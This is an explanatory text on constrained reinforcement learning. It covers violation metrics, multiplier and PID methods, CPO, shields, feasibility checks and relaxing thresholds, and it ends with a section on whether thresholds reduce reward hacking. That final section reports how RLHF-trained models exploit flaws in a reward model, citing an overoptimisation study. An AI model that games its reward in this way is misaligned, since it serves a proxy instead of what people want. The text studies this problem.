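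*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a way to design a reward function without training an agent on any candidates. Two copies of a language model, acting as stakeholder and facilitator, agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic policy, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. Software then generates pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long lockdown and more cases under a mild one. A person or a language model says which outcome is better, and the system fits a weight for each feature to these answers.

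In tests on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway driving, these rewards ranked real trajectories more consistently with the true reward than rewards written directly by a language model did. Even when the language model was given an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the reward it wrote was often no better aligned than one written without any description. A client who puts precise limits in a prompt therefore can't assume that the resulting reward reflects them. The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doesn't guarantee any particular limit either, because it also produces a weighted sum of features.

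## Violations while the system is still learning

Rejecting a bad policy with a feasibility filter doesn't undo the violations the policy caused during training. Suppose a team runs Reward Copilot's search on a live database and trains a policy for an hour on each of ten candidate rewards. If each policy spends 12 minutes below the required throughput, customers get two hours of slow service whichever candidate is chosen. Reward Copilot's preference for early compliance doesn't prevent this, because it can only score breaches after they happen.

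### Three questions about compliance

Someone who trains a policy entirely in a simulator only needs to know whether the final policy meets the specification, because if a simulated robot falls ten thousand times during training, the only loss is computing time.

On a live server, the total amount of violation during training matters too. Each slow minute does some harm, but none is a disaster, so the operator can weigh the total against the value of a better policy.

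The owner of a physical robot also has to consider whether any single training episode was unacceptable, because one bad fall can break the robot and later safe episodes don't undo the damage.

An episode can also break a limit partway through and still meet it at the end. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) distinguishes limits on an episode's final total from "anytime" limits, which the running total must respect at every step. Suppose a drone's battery holds 100 units, and a plan uses 60 units on each of two flights and then recharges 40. The final total of 80 is within the limit, but the drone would run out of power during the second flight. The distinction matters only when a cost can be negative, as recharging is here. Otherwise the running total never falls, so its final value is also its highest.

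### Two ways to add up violations

Let π_k be the policy used in training episode k, J_C(π_k) its expected cost and d the limit. Write [x]₊ for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Researchers total the violations over K episodes in two ways:

$$\text{weak violation} = \left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\right]_+, \qquad \text{strong violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_C(\pi_k)-d\big]_+.$$

Weak violation is the total amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit across all episodes, with episodes under the limit subtracted and a negative total counted as zero. Strong violation adds up the excess only from episodes that are over the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and the learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 15 and 5. After 1,000 episodes, the strong violation is 2,500, but the weak violation is 0 because the episodes under the limit offset those over it. Efroni,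 Mannor and Pirotta (2020) call this effect "error cancellations" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*.

Weak violation is a reasonable measure for money but not for driving. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* that a car can't make up for earlier crashes by being overly safe later. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the examples of power grids, where repeated violations put stress on equipment, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm.

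A strong total also caps the number of bad episodes. If the total is 2,500, at most 250 episodes can have exceeded the limit by 10 or more. A weak total of zero is compatible with any number of such episodes.

However, both totals use each policy's expected cost, so they can leave out breaches that happen by chance. For example, the coin-tossing policy from the background section adds nothing to either total, even though half its episodes cost twice the limit. A low strong total therefore doesn't show the robot's owner that individual episodes stayed within the limit.

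### What the guarantees cover

Theoretical guarantees usually describe how fast the total violation grows with the number of episodes, K. If the total grows in proportion to √K, 100 times as many episodes produce 10 times as much violation, so the average per episode falls to a tenth.

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms that learn in an unknown constrained MDP with a finite number of states. Two of them plan each episode by solving a linear program, and their strong violation grows no faster than about √K. The other two adjust Lagrange multipliers. The researchers could prove the √K rate for these two only for weak violation, and left open whether a stronger result was possible. This gap mattered because many practical algorithms rely on multipliers, whereas linear programs scale poorly to large problems.

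*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) bounds the average excess over all episodes so far. The guarantee holds at any point in training, which is useful for a system that keeps learning after deployment. Episodes under the limit can cancel out breaches in this average too. But the proof seems to support a stronger claim. It bounds each episode's excess by a quantity that is never negative, so the sum of these quantities should also bound the strong violation.

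For multiplier methods, the problem is in the algorithm as well as the proofs. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) ran a standard multiplier method on small random problems with five states, five actions and a constraint that conflicted with the reward. The policy kept swinging across the limit without settling, and a higher learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller. The team's own method did settle on a compliant policy, but it scored worse than the standard method when judged by weak totals.

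Their method adds a bonus for keeping the policy random and shrinks each multiplier slightly at every update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;(1-\eta\tau)\lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big).$$

This is the usual multiplier update except for the factor (1 − ητ), where τ sets the strength of both additions. The method also caps the multiplier. Müller and colleagues proved that its strong violation grows no faster than about K^0.93, the first such result for a method that updates the policy and multipliers together efficiently. The guarantee is weak because, at that rate, cutting the average violation to a tenth could take roughly 100 trillion times as many episodes, compared with 100 times as many at √K. The method did better in the simulations, but with settings chosen by experiment instead of those in the proof.

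Later methods improve on this rate in different ways. "Lost reward" below counts only the episodes that earn less than the best feasible policy.

| Method | Strong violation | Lost reward | Guarantee for the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K | √K | no |
| Zuo and colleagues | almost constant | K^(5/6) | yes |

Stradi and colleagues set the multiplier to zero when the policy complies under an optimistic estimate, and to (L + 1)/ρ otherwise. L is the length of an episode, and ρ is the margin by which the safest possible policy meets the limits. With 100 steps and a margin of 2, the multiplier is 50.5, but with a margin of 0.1 it is 1,010. The designer has to supply ρ, which may be hard to know before training.

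Zuo and colleagues make the limit stricter at first and relax it as the learner gathers data. If the real limit is 10 and early cost estimates may be wrong by 3, the learner could aim for 7. The margin has to cover the error in each episode, because later caution can't reduce the strong total. Early caution reduces reward. After a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^(5/6) is 100,000, although the constants in front of these rates also matter. An "almost constant" total can still be large, because there may be many early breaches before they nearly stop adding up.

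A slowly growing strong total of violations doesn't guarantee that the last policy complies. For example, a learner that breaks its limit only in episodes whose number is a perfect square would do so just 100 times in 10,000 episodes, including the last.

Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, compare upper bounds on the number of episodes different methods need to produce a single final policy within about ε of both the best reward and the limits. The bound is proportional to ε^−14 for Müller and colleagues' method, and to ε^−6 for Zuo and colleagues' method and the better version of Tran and colleagues' own. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 16,384 in the first case and by 64 in the other two. It would multiply the known lower bound, which is proportional to ε^−2, by only 4, so there may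 be room for improvement. These figures don't describe how the learner behaves before it reaches its final policy.

### Why multipliers overshoot

A standard multiplier rises only after a violation, and it keeps rising until the cost falls back to the limit. By then the multiplier is often too large.

In the invented example below, the excess cost changes by 4 − λ each round, where λ is the multiplier from the previous round, so a multiplier of 4 would hold the cost steady. Training starts with the cost at its limit and λ at 0, and each update adds the current excess to λ.

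| Round | Excess cost | Multiplier after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | −4 | 4 |
| 5 | −4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The cycle repeats after round 6. In round 3 the cost is exactly at the limit, but the multiplier is twice what it should be, so the agent becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls while the agent stays under the limit, and reaches zero just before the cost starts to climb. The excesses in each cycle add up to zero, but the positive ones add up to 8.

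Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. A multiplier that adds up past errors is an "integral" controller, and badly tuned integral controllers oscillate in just this way. Engineers usually add two more terms to make a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, and Stooke and colleagues did the same for the multiplier:

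$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Δ is the current excess, I is the running total of past excesses (never allowed below zero), and ∂ is how much the cost has risen since the last update, or zero if it has fallen. The designer chooses the three coefficients. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is essentially the ordinary multiplier.

Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 stops the oscillation in the example. In round 1, the excess and the running total are both 4, so the multiplier jumps to 8. In round 2, the excess and the proportional term are both 0, so the multiplier drops to 4 and stays there. Real training is noisier, and the multiplier won't settle this neatly.

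The derivative term can make the multiplier positive before a breach. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost rises from 10 to 18. The excess is −7, the running total is 0 and the rise is 8. With K_P and K_D both at 1, the multiplier becomes −7 + 0 + 8 = 1.

The controller needs frequent cost measurements and some tuning. According to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the controller has worked in experiments but has no theoretical guarantees.

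### Evidence from Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. A robot moves around an arena to reach goals or press buttons, and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, with hazards placed at random, often in the robot's way, so avoiding them conflicts with doing the task quickly.

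The team used four tasks, one with a simple point robot, one with a car and two with Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. They measured the strong violation over all of training and averaged each setting over four runs. With the ordinary multiplier, oscillation or overshoot appeared in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

On one Doggo task with a cost limit of 50, a large enough K_I removed the oscillations even without the other terms, but the robot earned less reward because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes and the robot learned little about its task in many updates. With a proportional term, most oscillations disappeared for K_I above 0.0001 and the reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1, so a designer could change K_I by a factor of nearly 1,000 without losing much of either benefit. The proportional term reduced total violation on all four tasks when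 K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

These results are based on average violation, and a limit of 50 lets the robot touch hazards in every episode. The tests therefore measure how well a learner controls the amount of violation, not whether it can avoid a single serious accident. Safety-Gymnasium, a successor released in 2023, has a wider range of tasks.

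The newer methods with stronger guarantees have so far been tested on easier problems. Zuo and colleagues report near-zero violation per episode on problems with few states. Tran and colleagues found that their method settled down on an artificial problem, while a version without the damping terms oscillated more. Neither result shows how well the method would work on a robot like Doggo.

### Why zero violation needs prior knowledge

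Suppose a robot faces two unlabelled buttons, one of which starts a saw. If it picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of starting the saw on its first press. If it always tries the left button first, it starts the saw in every room where the left button controls it. The robot can rely on pressing neither only if someone already knows that doing nothing is safe.

Müller and colleagues point out that a learner in an unknown constrained MDP can't identify an unsafe action until it has tried it at least once. A better algorithm can reduce the number of breaches, but it can't rule them out from the first step without further assumptions, such as a safe starting policy, a model of the environment, or a guarantee that similar actions have similar effects. Breaches during training in a simulator do no damage, but the simulator is also a form of prior knowledge and may be wrong.

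### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. At each update, CPO uses data from the current policy to predict the cost of nearby policies, then picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those it predicts will comply. A policy is "nearby" if its action probabilities diverge from the current policy's by at most δ on average.

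The prediction gets less reliable as the policies move apart, because the new policy may visit different states. If the estimates are exact and the update has a solution, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here ε is the largest change, across all states, in expected future cost when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses every action after it. The new policy can exceed the limit by at most the second term.

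With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that term is about 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Reducing δ to 0.000001 lowers the term to 1.4, but then each update can barely change the policy, and training needs far more data. The bound covers the worst case, so actual violations may be much smaller.

CPO can also keep its updates within the limit only if its current policy complies or nearly complies, and an untrained policy often doesn't. Stooke and colleagues add that each update involves a time-consuming search for an acceptable step. They report that simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better in the original Safety Gym comparison, despite CPO's guarantee for every update.

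### Starting from a safe policy

If the designer already has a policy that complies, the learner can use it as a fallback. In one version, called conservative exploration, the learner follows the safe policy until it is far enough below the limit to try something new. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 10 per episode, the safe policy averages 6, and an experimental episode might reach 50. Each safe episode falls 4 below the limit and each experiment may exceed it by 40, so the learner needs ten safe episodes before each experiment.

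Efroni and colleagues explain that such methods can guarantee, with high probability, that the learner performs nearly as well as the safe policy, or better, throughout training. They add that the methods do badly in practice because they are too cautious. In the example, the learner gains almost no new information from ten episodes out of eleven.

The budget also lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, even though the low-cost episodes must come first. This suits the live server, whose operator cares about total cost, but it doesn't protect the robot, which could break in the one experimental episode.

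Some methods aim to keep every policy within its limits. Efroni and colleagues describe one from 2020 that does so with high probability if the first policy is safe and the learner already knows how its actions change the state. They consider these requirements too strong for practical use.

### Shields that replace unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that would lead to a violation. It can prevent violations from the first episode, when the policy is still acting at random. This guarantee holds only if the shield's model of the environment is right and a safe action is always available.

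A shield has to predict violations early enough to prevent them. Suppose the cart on the crowded bench must stay within 0.5 units of the centre and can decelerate by at most 2 units per second squared. If it is moving outward at 1 unit per second, it needs v²/(2a) = 1/4 of a unit to stop, so the shield must start braking when the cart is 0.25 units from the centre. If the braking strength in the shield's model is twice the true value, the shield waits until the cart is 0.125 units from the limit, and the cart overshoots by 0.125 units.

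The shield enforces only the limit it was written for, so braking may also make the pole fall. A large safety margin reduces reward by blocking actions that would have been safe. If the designer removes the shield after training, the policy may be unsafe because the agent never had to learn to brake.

Tran and colleagues note that handcrafted safety rules are hard to design for long, complex tasks. Stooke and colleagues report that a related family of methods, which adjust the agent's actions, has had mixed results and takes considerable effort to implement. Shields work best for limits that engineers can already calculate, such as stopping distances. They are less useful for a requirement like "at most 1% of steps in lava", which allows occasional breaches.

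### Ending the episode at a breach

The simplest safeguard is to end the episode as soon as the agent breaks a limit. CartPole already does this when the cart goes more than 2.4 units from the centre, so the designer of the bench version could change that number to 0.5. Each episode would then contain at most one breach. This assumes that a sensor detects the breach immediately and that stopping is safe, as it is for a cart but not for a drone in mid-air.

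Ending an episode at the first breach also changes what the agent learns. In CartPole it discourages breaches, because the agent loses the rest of its reward. But if a task gives −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, breaking a limit at step 10 returns −10, while reaching the goal at step 100 returns −100. The breach then needs an additional penalty of more than 90 to make reaching the goal the better option. Ending episodes this way gives the agent no practice at recovering from a breach, and early in training the agent may rarely get far enough to see the later parts of the task.

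Brantley and colleagues study a stricter version in which a budget covers the whole of training. Learning stops when the budget runs out, as when a car runs out of fuel. Their algorithm plans with slightly less than the full budget to leave room for errors in its estimates. The designer wants a limit on the total in this case because the car can use the same fuel only once.

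## When the requirements conflict or cannot be met

A specification may have no solution, even when each of its thresholds looks reasonable. With a fitness function, by contrast, one policy always scores highest, even if a team trains ten and all of them are bad.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set up such a conflict in the three-place monitoring task, where the agent has to leave R0 after every visit but can stay in R1 or R2. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless run adds up to 10 discounted steps. The specification requires 7 points from R1, which earns 1 point per step, and 9 points from R2, which earns 1.2 points per step. These requirements take 7 and 7.5 discounted steps respectively. An agent that heads straight for R1 or R2 and stays there spends about 9 discounted steps in it, averaged over the possible starting places, so it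 can meet either requirement alone. Meeting both would take 14.5 discounted steps, more than the 10 available.

### Checking whether a solution exists

In a small problem with known transition probabilities, a computer can settle the question without any learning. Let x(s, a) be the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. These shares can't be negative, and they have to be consistent with how the environment moves:

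$$\sum_a x(s,a) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{y,b} P(s \mid y,b)\,x(y,b) \;=\; (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | y, b) is the probability of moving to s after taking action b in state y. The equation says that the agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. Each limit on expected cost adds one more condition:

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_k(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d_k.$$

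All of these conditions are linear, so standard software can find shares that satisfy them or show that none exist. A solution gives a policy, which chooses each action in proportion to its share of the time spent in that state. The monitoring task has no solution, because the shares for R1 and R2 would have to be at least 0.70 and 0.75, and all the shares must add up to 1.

On a small planning problem in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026), solving one such program took about 0.002 seconds, and trying 65 tolerances took about 0.13 seconds. A designer can therefore check which thresholds are possible before choosing one. The same kind of program can also find the strictest possible threshold. Ding and colleagues did this for a random problem with 20 states and five actions, where the highest reachable value was 5.56. They then required a value of at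 least 8 to test how their method handled an impossible requirement.

This check needs an accurate model. If the designer has several candidate models and wants a policy that works under the worst of them, even finding a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard, according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026). No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most researchers believe none exists.

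### Why deterministic policies make it harder

The linear conditions may have only randomised solutions, which some designers can't accept. This isn't a problem with one requirement, because a deterministic policy can always maximise a single metric. With two or more requirements, deciding whether any deterministic policy meets them all is NP-hard. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, linked constrained problems to the classic problem of deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to the start.

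*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short version of the argument. Turn each point into a state and each one-way link into an action. Pay the agent 1 each time it leaves the starting point, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 1/2, an agent that returns every m steps earns

$$1 + \left(\tfrac12\right)^m + \left(\tfrac12\right)^{2m} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-(1/2)^m}.$$

Suppose there are four points. A loop of four steps earns 16/15, or about 1.07. A loop of three earns 1.14, a loop of two earns 1.33, and an agent that never returns earns 1. If the total must be at least 16/15 and at most 16/15, only a loop of exactly four steps complies. A deterministic policy makes the same choice whenever it reaches a given point, so its loop can't pass through any point twice and must visit all four. Anyone who could quickly check whether any deterministic policy meets both limits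 could therefore solve the puzzle quickly too.

The check is easy when the agent can randomise, because it can then meet the limits without solving the puzzle. If the network allows it, the agent can choose a two-step loop one time in five and a path that never returns the other four times. Its average is also 16/15, though it may never visit some of the points.

McMahan showed in 2025 that allowing small violations of the constraints removes much of this difficulty. For a problem with finitely many states and a fixed number of constraints, his algorithm runs in polynomial time. It either correctly reports that no policy complies, or returns a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best compliant one and exceeds each limit by at most ε. It handles deterministic policies as well as chance constraints, which are NP-hard to solve exactly even with randomised policies.

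The algorithm treats the remaining budget as part of the state. At each step the agent picks an action and divides its budget among the possible next states. Rounding the budgets to multiples of a small unit keeps the number of combinations manageable, and the unit is small enough that the rounding errors total at most ε.

A returned policy doesn't prove that the specification can be met exactly, since the algorithm may return a near miss when no exact solution exists. The bound on running time is polynomial but grows quickly. Doubling the number of states multiplies it by 64 with one constraint and by 1,024 with two. If the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy within ε of every limit is NP-hard.

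### When training fails and nobody knows why

Deep reinforcement learning has no such check. If a trained policy misses a threshold, the specification may be impossible to meet, or the learner may have failed to find a policy that meets it. Chamon and Ribeiro note in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that, for typical models with adjustable parameters, it is challenging even to find a solution that meets the requirements. In the experiments on the standing robot, PPO-Lagrangian failed at a task that two other learners managed under the same limits.

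One policy that complies over enough test episodes shows that the specification is achievable, but failed runs, however many, do not prove it impossible. The easiest check is therefore whether an existing controller, a hand-written script or a human operator already meets the limits, even if none of them performs well on the main objective.

If no example turns up, the designer can drop the main reward and train on each requirement alone. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, with no multipliers to tune. If a policy falls far short on its only requirement, that points to a bad threshold, a faulty metric or a weak learner, since there is no other requirement to conflict with. If every requirement passes alone, the designer can train on pairs. Five requirements need five single runs and ten paired runs, before repeats with different seeds. In the monitoring task, both single runs would pass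 and the paired run would fail, which would point to a conflict between the two requirements. Three requirements can also conflict when every pair is compatible, for example if each one takes 40% of the agent's time.

Loosening the thresholds also helps. If training succeeds with all of them relaxed by 30%, the designer can tighten them in stages, starting each stage from the last policy that complied. A learner that gets stuck at the same point with several seeds and a different algorithm has probably reached a real limit. Sometimes simple arithmetic shows that the requirements cannot be met, as when they needed 14.5 steps out of 10.

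A multiplier that keeps growing, as in Roy and colleagues' test, is a further clue that the requirements conflict or cannot be met. Slow learning can produce the same pattern, so a growing multiplier is only a reason to run the other checks.

### The multiplier as a price

Once training has found a compliant policy, the multipliers show what each threshold costs. Let V*(d) be the best expected return possible under a limit d. If the limit moves by a small amount Δ,

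$$V^*(d+\Delta) \approx V^*(d) + \lambda\,\Delta.$$

The multiplier λ is the return gained per unit that the designer relaxes the limit. If λ is zero, relaxing the limit slightly would not increase the return.

In Szepesvári's two-state example, if the requirement is J_1 ≥ θ instead of J_1 ≥ 0, the best feasible reward is 0.5 − θ for any θ from −0.5 to 0.25. Lowering θ by 0.1 within this range raises that reward by 0.1, which is why the multiplier is 1. If θ is above 0.25, no policy can meet the requirement.

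In an invented example, a database must process as many requests as possible within limits on average memory and average power. The best policy that meets both limits handles 8,900 requests per second, but the client would like 9,500.

| | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 16 GB | 300 W |
| Multiplier (requests per second) | 150 per GB | 20 per watt |
| Monthly cost of one more unit | $3.00 | $0.20 |
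| Requests per second gained per dollar | 50 | 100 |

Power is the better limit to renegotiate because raising it costs less for the same gain. An extra 600 requests per second would take about 30 more watts, at $6 a month, or 4 more gigabytes of memory, at $12 a month. Memory has the larger multiplier only because of the units used.

These figures are best-case estimates. Ding and colleagues prove that V* is concave, so each further unit of relaxation gains the same or less. Allowing 30 more watts would therefore gain at most 600 requests per second, and the designer has to retrain to find the actual gain. For the same reason, lowering the limit by 30 watts would lose at least 600.

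The Lagrange multiplier also gives little warning that a specification is close to impossible. In the two-state example it stays at 1 all the way to θ = 0.25, whereas *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) sketches a multiplier that climbs towards infinity as a limit approaches the point where no solution exists.

A multiplier read off during training may not measure how much return the designer would gain by slightly relaxing a requirement. If the multiplier is still oscillating, an average over many updates is safer to use than its latest value. If the algorithm normalises the weights to add up to 1, the designer has to divide the multiplier by the weight on the main reward. If no policy meets the requirements, there is no best compliant return to improve on, so the multiplier can't measure that gain.

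### Paying for slack

A designer can also let training choose how far to relax each limit. In resilient constrained learning, limit d_k becomes d_k + u_k, where u_k ≥ 0 is the amount of relaxation, and the learner pays a cost h(u) for it:

$$\max_{\pi,\;u \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - h(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k + u_k.$$

Optimisation textbooks call u_k a slack variable. It measures how far the policy may miss the original limit, but elsewhere in this subject "slack" usually means the margin by which a policy meets a limit.

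Hounie and colleagues developed the method for supervised learning, and Ding and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning. Training adds one update to the usual two. It raises u_k while the multiplier is higher than the cost of relaxing a little further, and lowers u_k while the multiplier is below that cost. It settles where the two are equal. With h(u) = α(u_1² + u_2² + …), this happens at

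$$u_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{2\alpha}.$$

Thresholds that cost the most reward therefore get relaxed the most.

The monitoring task, which aims to spend as much time as possible in R0, is simple enough to solve by hand. Giving up one point in R1 frees one discounted step, so the R1 multiplier is 1. Giving up one point in R2 frees 1/1.2 of a step, so the R2 multiplier is about 0.83. At α = 0.1, the value Ding and colleagues chose, the rule lowers the R1 threshold by 5 points, to 2, and the R2 threshold by about 4.2, to 4.8. At α = 1, the same multipliers would lower the thresholds by only 0.5 and 0.4, which leaves the task impossible. The multipliers then rise until the relaxation is just large enough for some policy to comply.

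| Discounted steps (out of 10) | R0 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requirements | as many as possible | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Cheap relaxation (α = 0.1) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Expensive relaxation (α = 1) | 0.3 | 4.1 | 5.5 |

When the relaxation cost is low, the agent relaxes the requirements far more than it needs to, because the value of time in R0 outweighs that cost. When the cost is high, the agent is in R0 only if it starts there. The designer has no more basis for choosing α than for choosing the penalty weights that thresholds were supposed to replace. Hounie and colleagues show that a linear relaxation cost is equivalent to a fixed penalty whenever the policy doesn't do better than the original limit. The method's advantage is that it reports each relaxation in the threshold's own units, so the designer can see that R1 now gets 2 points instead of 7 and reject the result.

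Ding and colleagues also tested a larger version, in which a robot monitors three areas of a ten-by-ten grid under requirements it can't meet. When trained without relaxation, the robot ignored the area where it was supposed to spend as much time as possible, but with relaxation it divided its time among all three. On the random problem with 20 states, the simpler of their two algorithms kept oscillating when the penalty for relaxation was very small, while the other settled.

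Relaxing limits can help even when the original ones can be met. In one of Hounie and colleagues' experiments, a classifier had to recognise handwritten digits and meet requirements for handling rotated, shifted and rescaled images. On a dataset of shifted digits, accuracy was 94.6% with no requirements, 93.7% with strict limits and 95.2% with the resilient version. The method relaxed the requirements that didn't suit the data the most.

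Relaxing a limit is unsuitable when it protects people from injury. The designer can leave out the slack variable for such a limit, so that only the other limits can be relaxed.

### Ranking the requirements

Someone who can't put a cost on relaxation may still know which requirement matters most. Thresholded lexicographic ordering uses only the thresholds and their order. In the version that *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes, based on work by Gábor and colleagues, the agent learns a separate value Q_i(s, a) for each objective, which estimates the total it will collect after taking action a in state s. It then caps each value at that objective's threshold τ_i:

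$$\hat Q_i(s,a) = \min\big(\tau_i,\; Q_i(s,a)\big).$$

The agent keeps the actions with the highest capped value on the most important objective, then compares those on the next objective, and so on. Suppose a car must have at least a 95% chance of avoiding a collision, and three manoeuvres have chances of 99%, 96% and 80%. After capping, the first two tie at 95%, so the car takes the faster one. If the chances were 90%, 85% and 80%, none would reach the threshold and the car would take the safest.

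The agent therefore always has something to do, even when the specification is impossible to meet. Unlike the product weights in HPRS, the ordering never lets a gain on a lower objective make up for a shortfall on a higher one. Lower objectives can fall far short as a result. If R1 ranks above R2 in the monitoring task, the best policy spends 7 discounted steps in R1 and has at most about 2.6 left for R2, roughly a third of what R2 requires.

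Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that existing learning methods are heuristics without guarantees, and that some can fail to reach the goal state. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that follow it, but that equation doesn't hold for these thresholded objectives.

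When transitions are random, an agent that checks a requirement only from its current state can fail to meet it overall. Suppose a delivery has two legs and must succeed at least 85% of the time. The first leg succeeds 90% of the time whatever the agent does. On the second leg, a fast route succeeds 90% of the time and a slow route always succeeds. An agent that has completed the first leg doesn't count the deliveries that failed there, so it calculates that both routes meet the requirement and takes the fast one. Only 81% of deliveries then succeed overall, whereas the slow route would have given 90%.

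Kewen Ding's honours thesis, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022), tested several remedies on a small problem about space traders. Redesigning the reward worked on this problem but wasn't enough for more general ones. Giving the agent statistics from all its episodes also helped, though it still didn't find the right policy in every run. Having the agent commit to a whole sequence of actions in advance avoids local decision-making, but the number of sequences grows too quickly for larger tasks. Noisy value estimates caused further errors, since a small error near a threshold can change which actions count as good enough.

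### Who should decide

Relaxing a threshold can move a loss from one group of people to another. Hounie and colleagues trained a shared image classifier for many clients with different data, requiring that no client's error be much worse than the average. They ranked the clients by accuracy under strict and resilient training, then compared clients at the same rank. Resilient training gave higher accuracy at 77% to 94% of ranks, but by 4.8 percentage points at most. At a few ranks, accuracy was much lower, by up to 23.3 points. The average improved because resilient training relaxed the requirement for the clients who were hardest to serve, whom the requirement was meant to protect.

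An engineer who sees only the average would probably accept that trade, but whoever set the requirement might not. That person should therefore make the decision. For a database, this is the client who wrote the specification. Nobody on the project can relax a legal limit on a machine's speed near people. The engineer's job is to explain what the trade would sacrifice and provide evidence that the original limits conflict.

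Automatic relaxation would be pointless if the owner had to approve every change to a threshold. The owner can instead set a range in advance, such as "up to 320 watts without asking", and the end of that range can serve as a hard limit during training.

The team should record any change to the specification, because the relaxed version soon looks like the original. If the monitoring agent's file lists only thresholds of 2 and 4.8, the agent could have a satisfaction rate of 100%, and a later reader couldn't tell that the original thresholds were 7 and 9. The record should give the original threshold, the new one, the reason for the change and who approved it. Test results should also include the score against the original thresholds, so that the team knows which requirements to try restoring if a better learner or faster hardware becomes available.

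## Do thresholds reduce reward hacking?

Reward hacking is still possible with thresholds, because a policy can meet every one of them in a way that nobody wanted. The argument for thresholds is that they should make this less likely. Most measures track what people want over ordinary values but not at extreme ones, and maximising a measure pushes a policy towards the extremes. A policy that only has to pass a threshold gains nothing by going there, so it should stay where the measure still tracks what people want.

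### A measure that stops working at 10

Suppose the true value V of a policy equals its measured score m up to 10, then falls by one for every further point:

$$V(m) = \begin{cases} m & m \le 10 \\ 20 - m & m > 10. \end{cases}$$

The highest score any policy can reach is 25, and a policy with that score has a true value of −5, which is lower than the true value of a policy that scores 0. If the requirement is "at least 8", a policy that scores 8 passes and has a true value of 8. But the policy that scores 25 also passes, so the threshold lets training stop at 8 without requiring it to.

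The outcome depends on how the learner chooses among the policies that pass:

| How the learner chooses | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 25 | −5 |
| At random between 8 and 25 | 16.5 on average | 3.3 on average |
| Start at 0, improve by less than 2 at a time, stop at the first pass | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| Pass, then maximise another quantity that rises with the score | 25 | −5 |

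Only the method in the third row works well, and it relies on a starting point, small steps and a stopping rule that are not part of the specification. The threshold also has to be set at the right level. With a threshold of 12, the best passing policy is worth 8, and with any threshold above 20, every passing policy has a negative value.

There is good evidence that measures fail in this way. Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer and a language model then learns to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its judgements. When they optimised hard against the second model, scores from the gold model eventually fell. *Reward Hacking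 in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that strong optimisation can lead models to systematically exploit small flaws in a measure.

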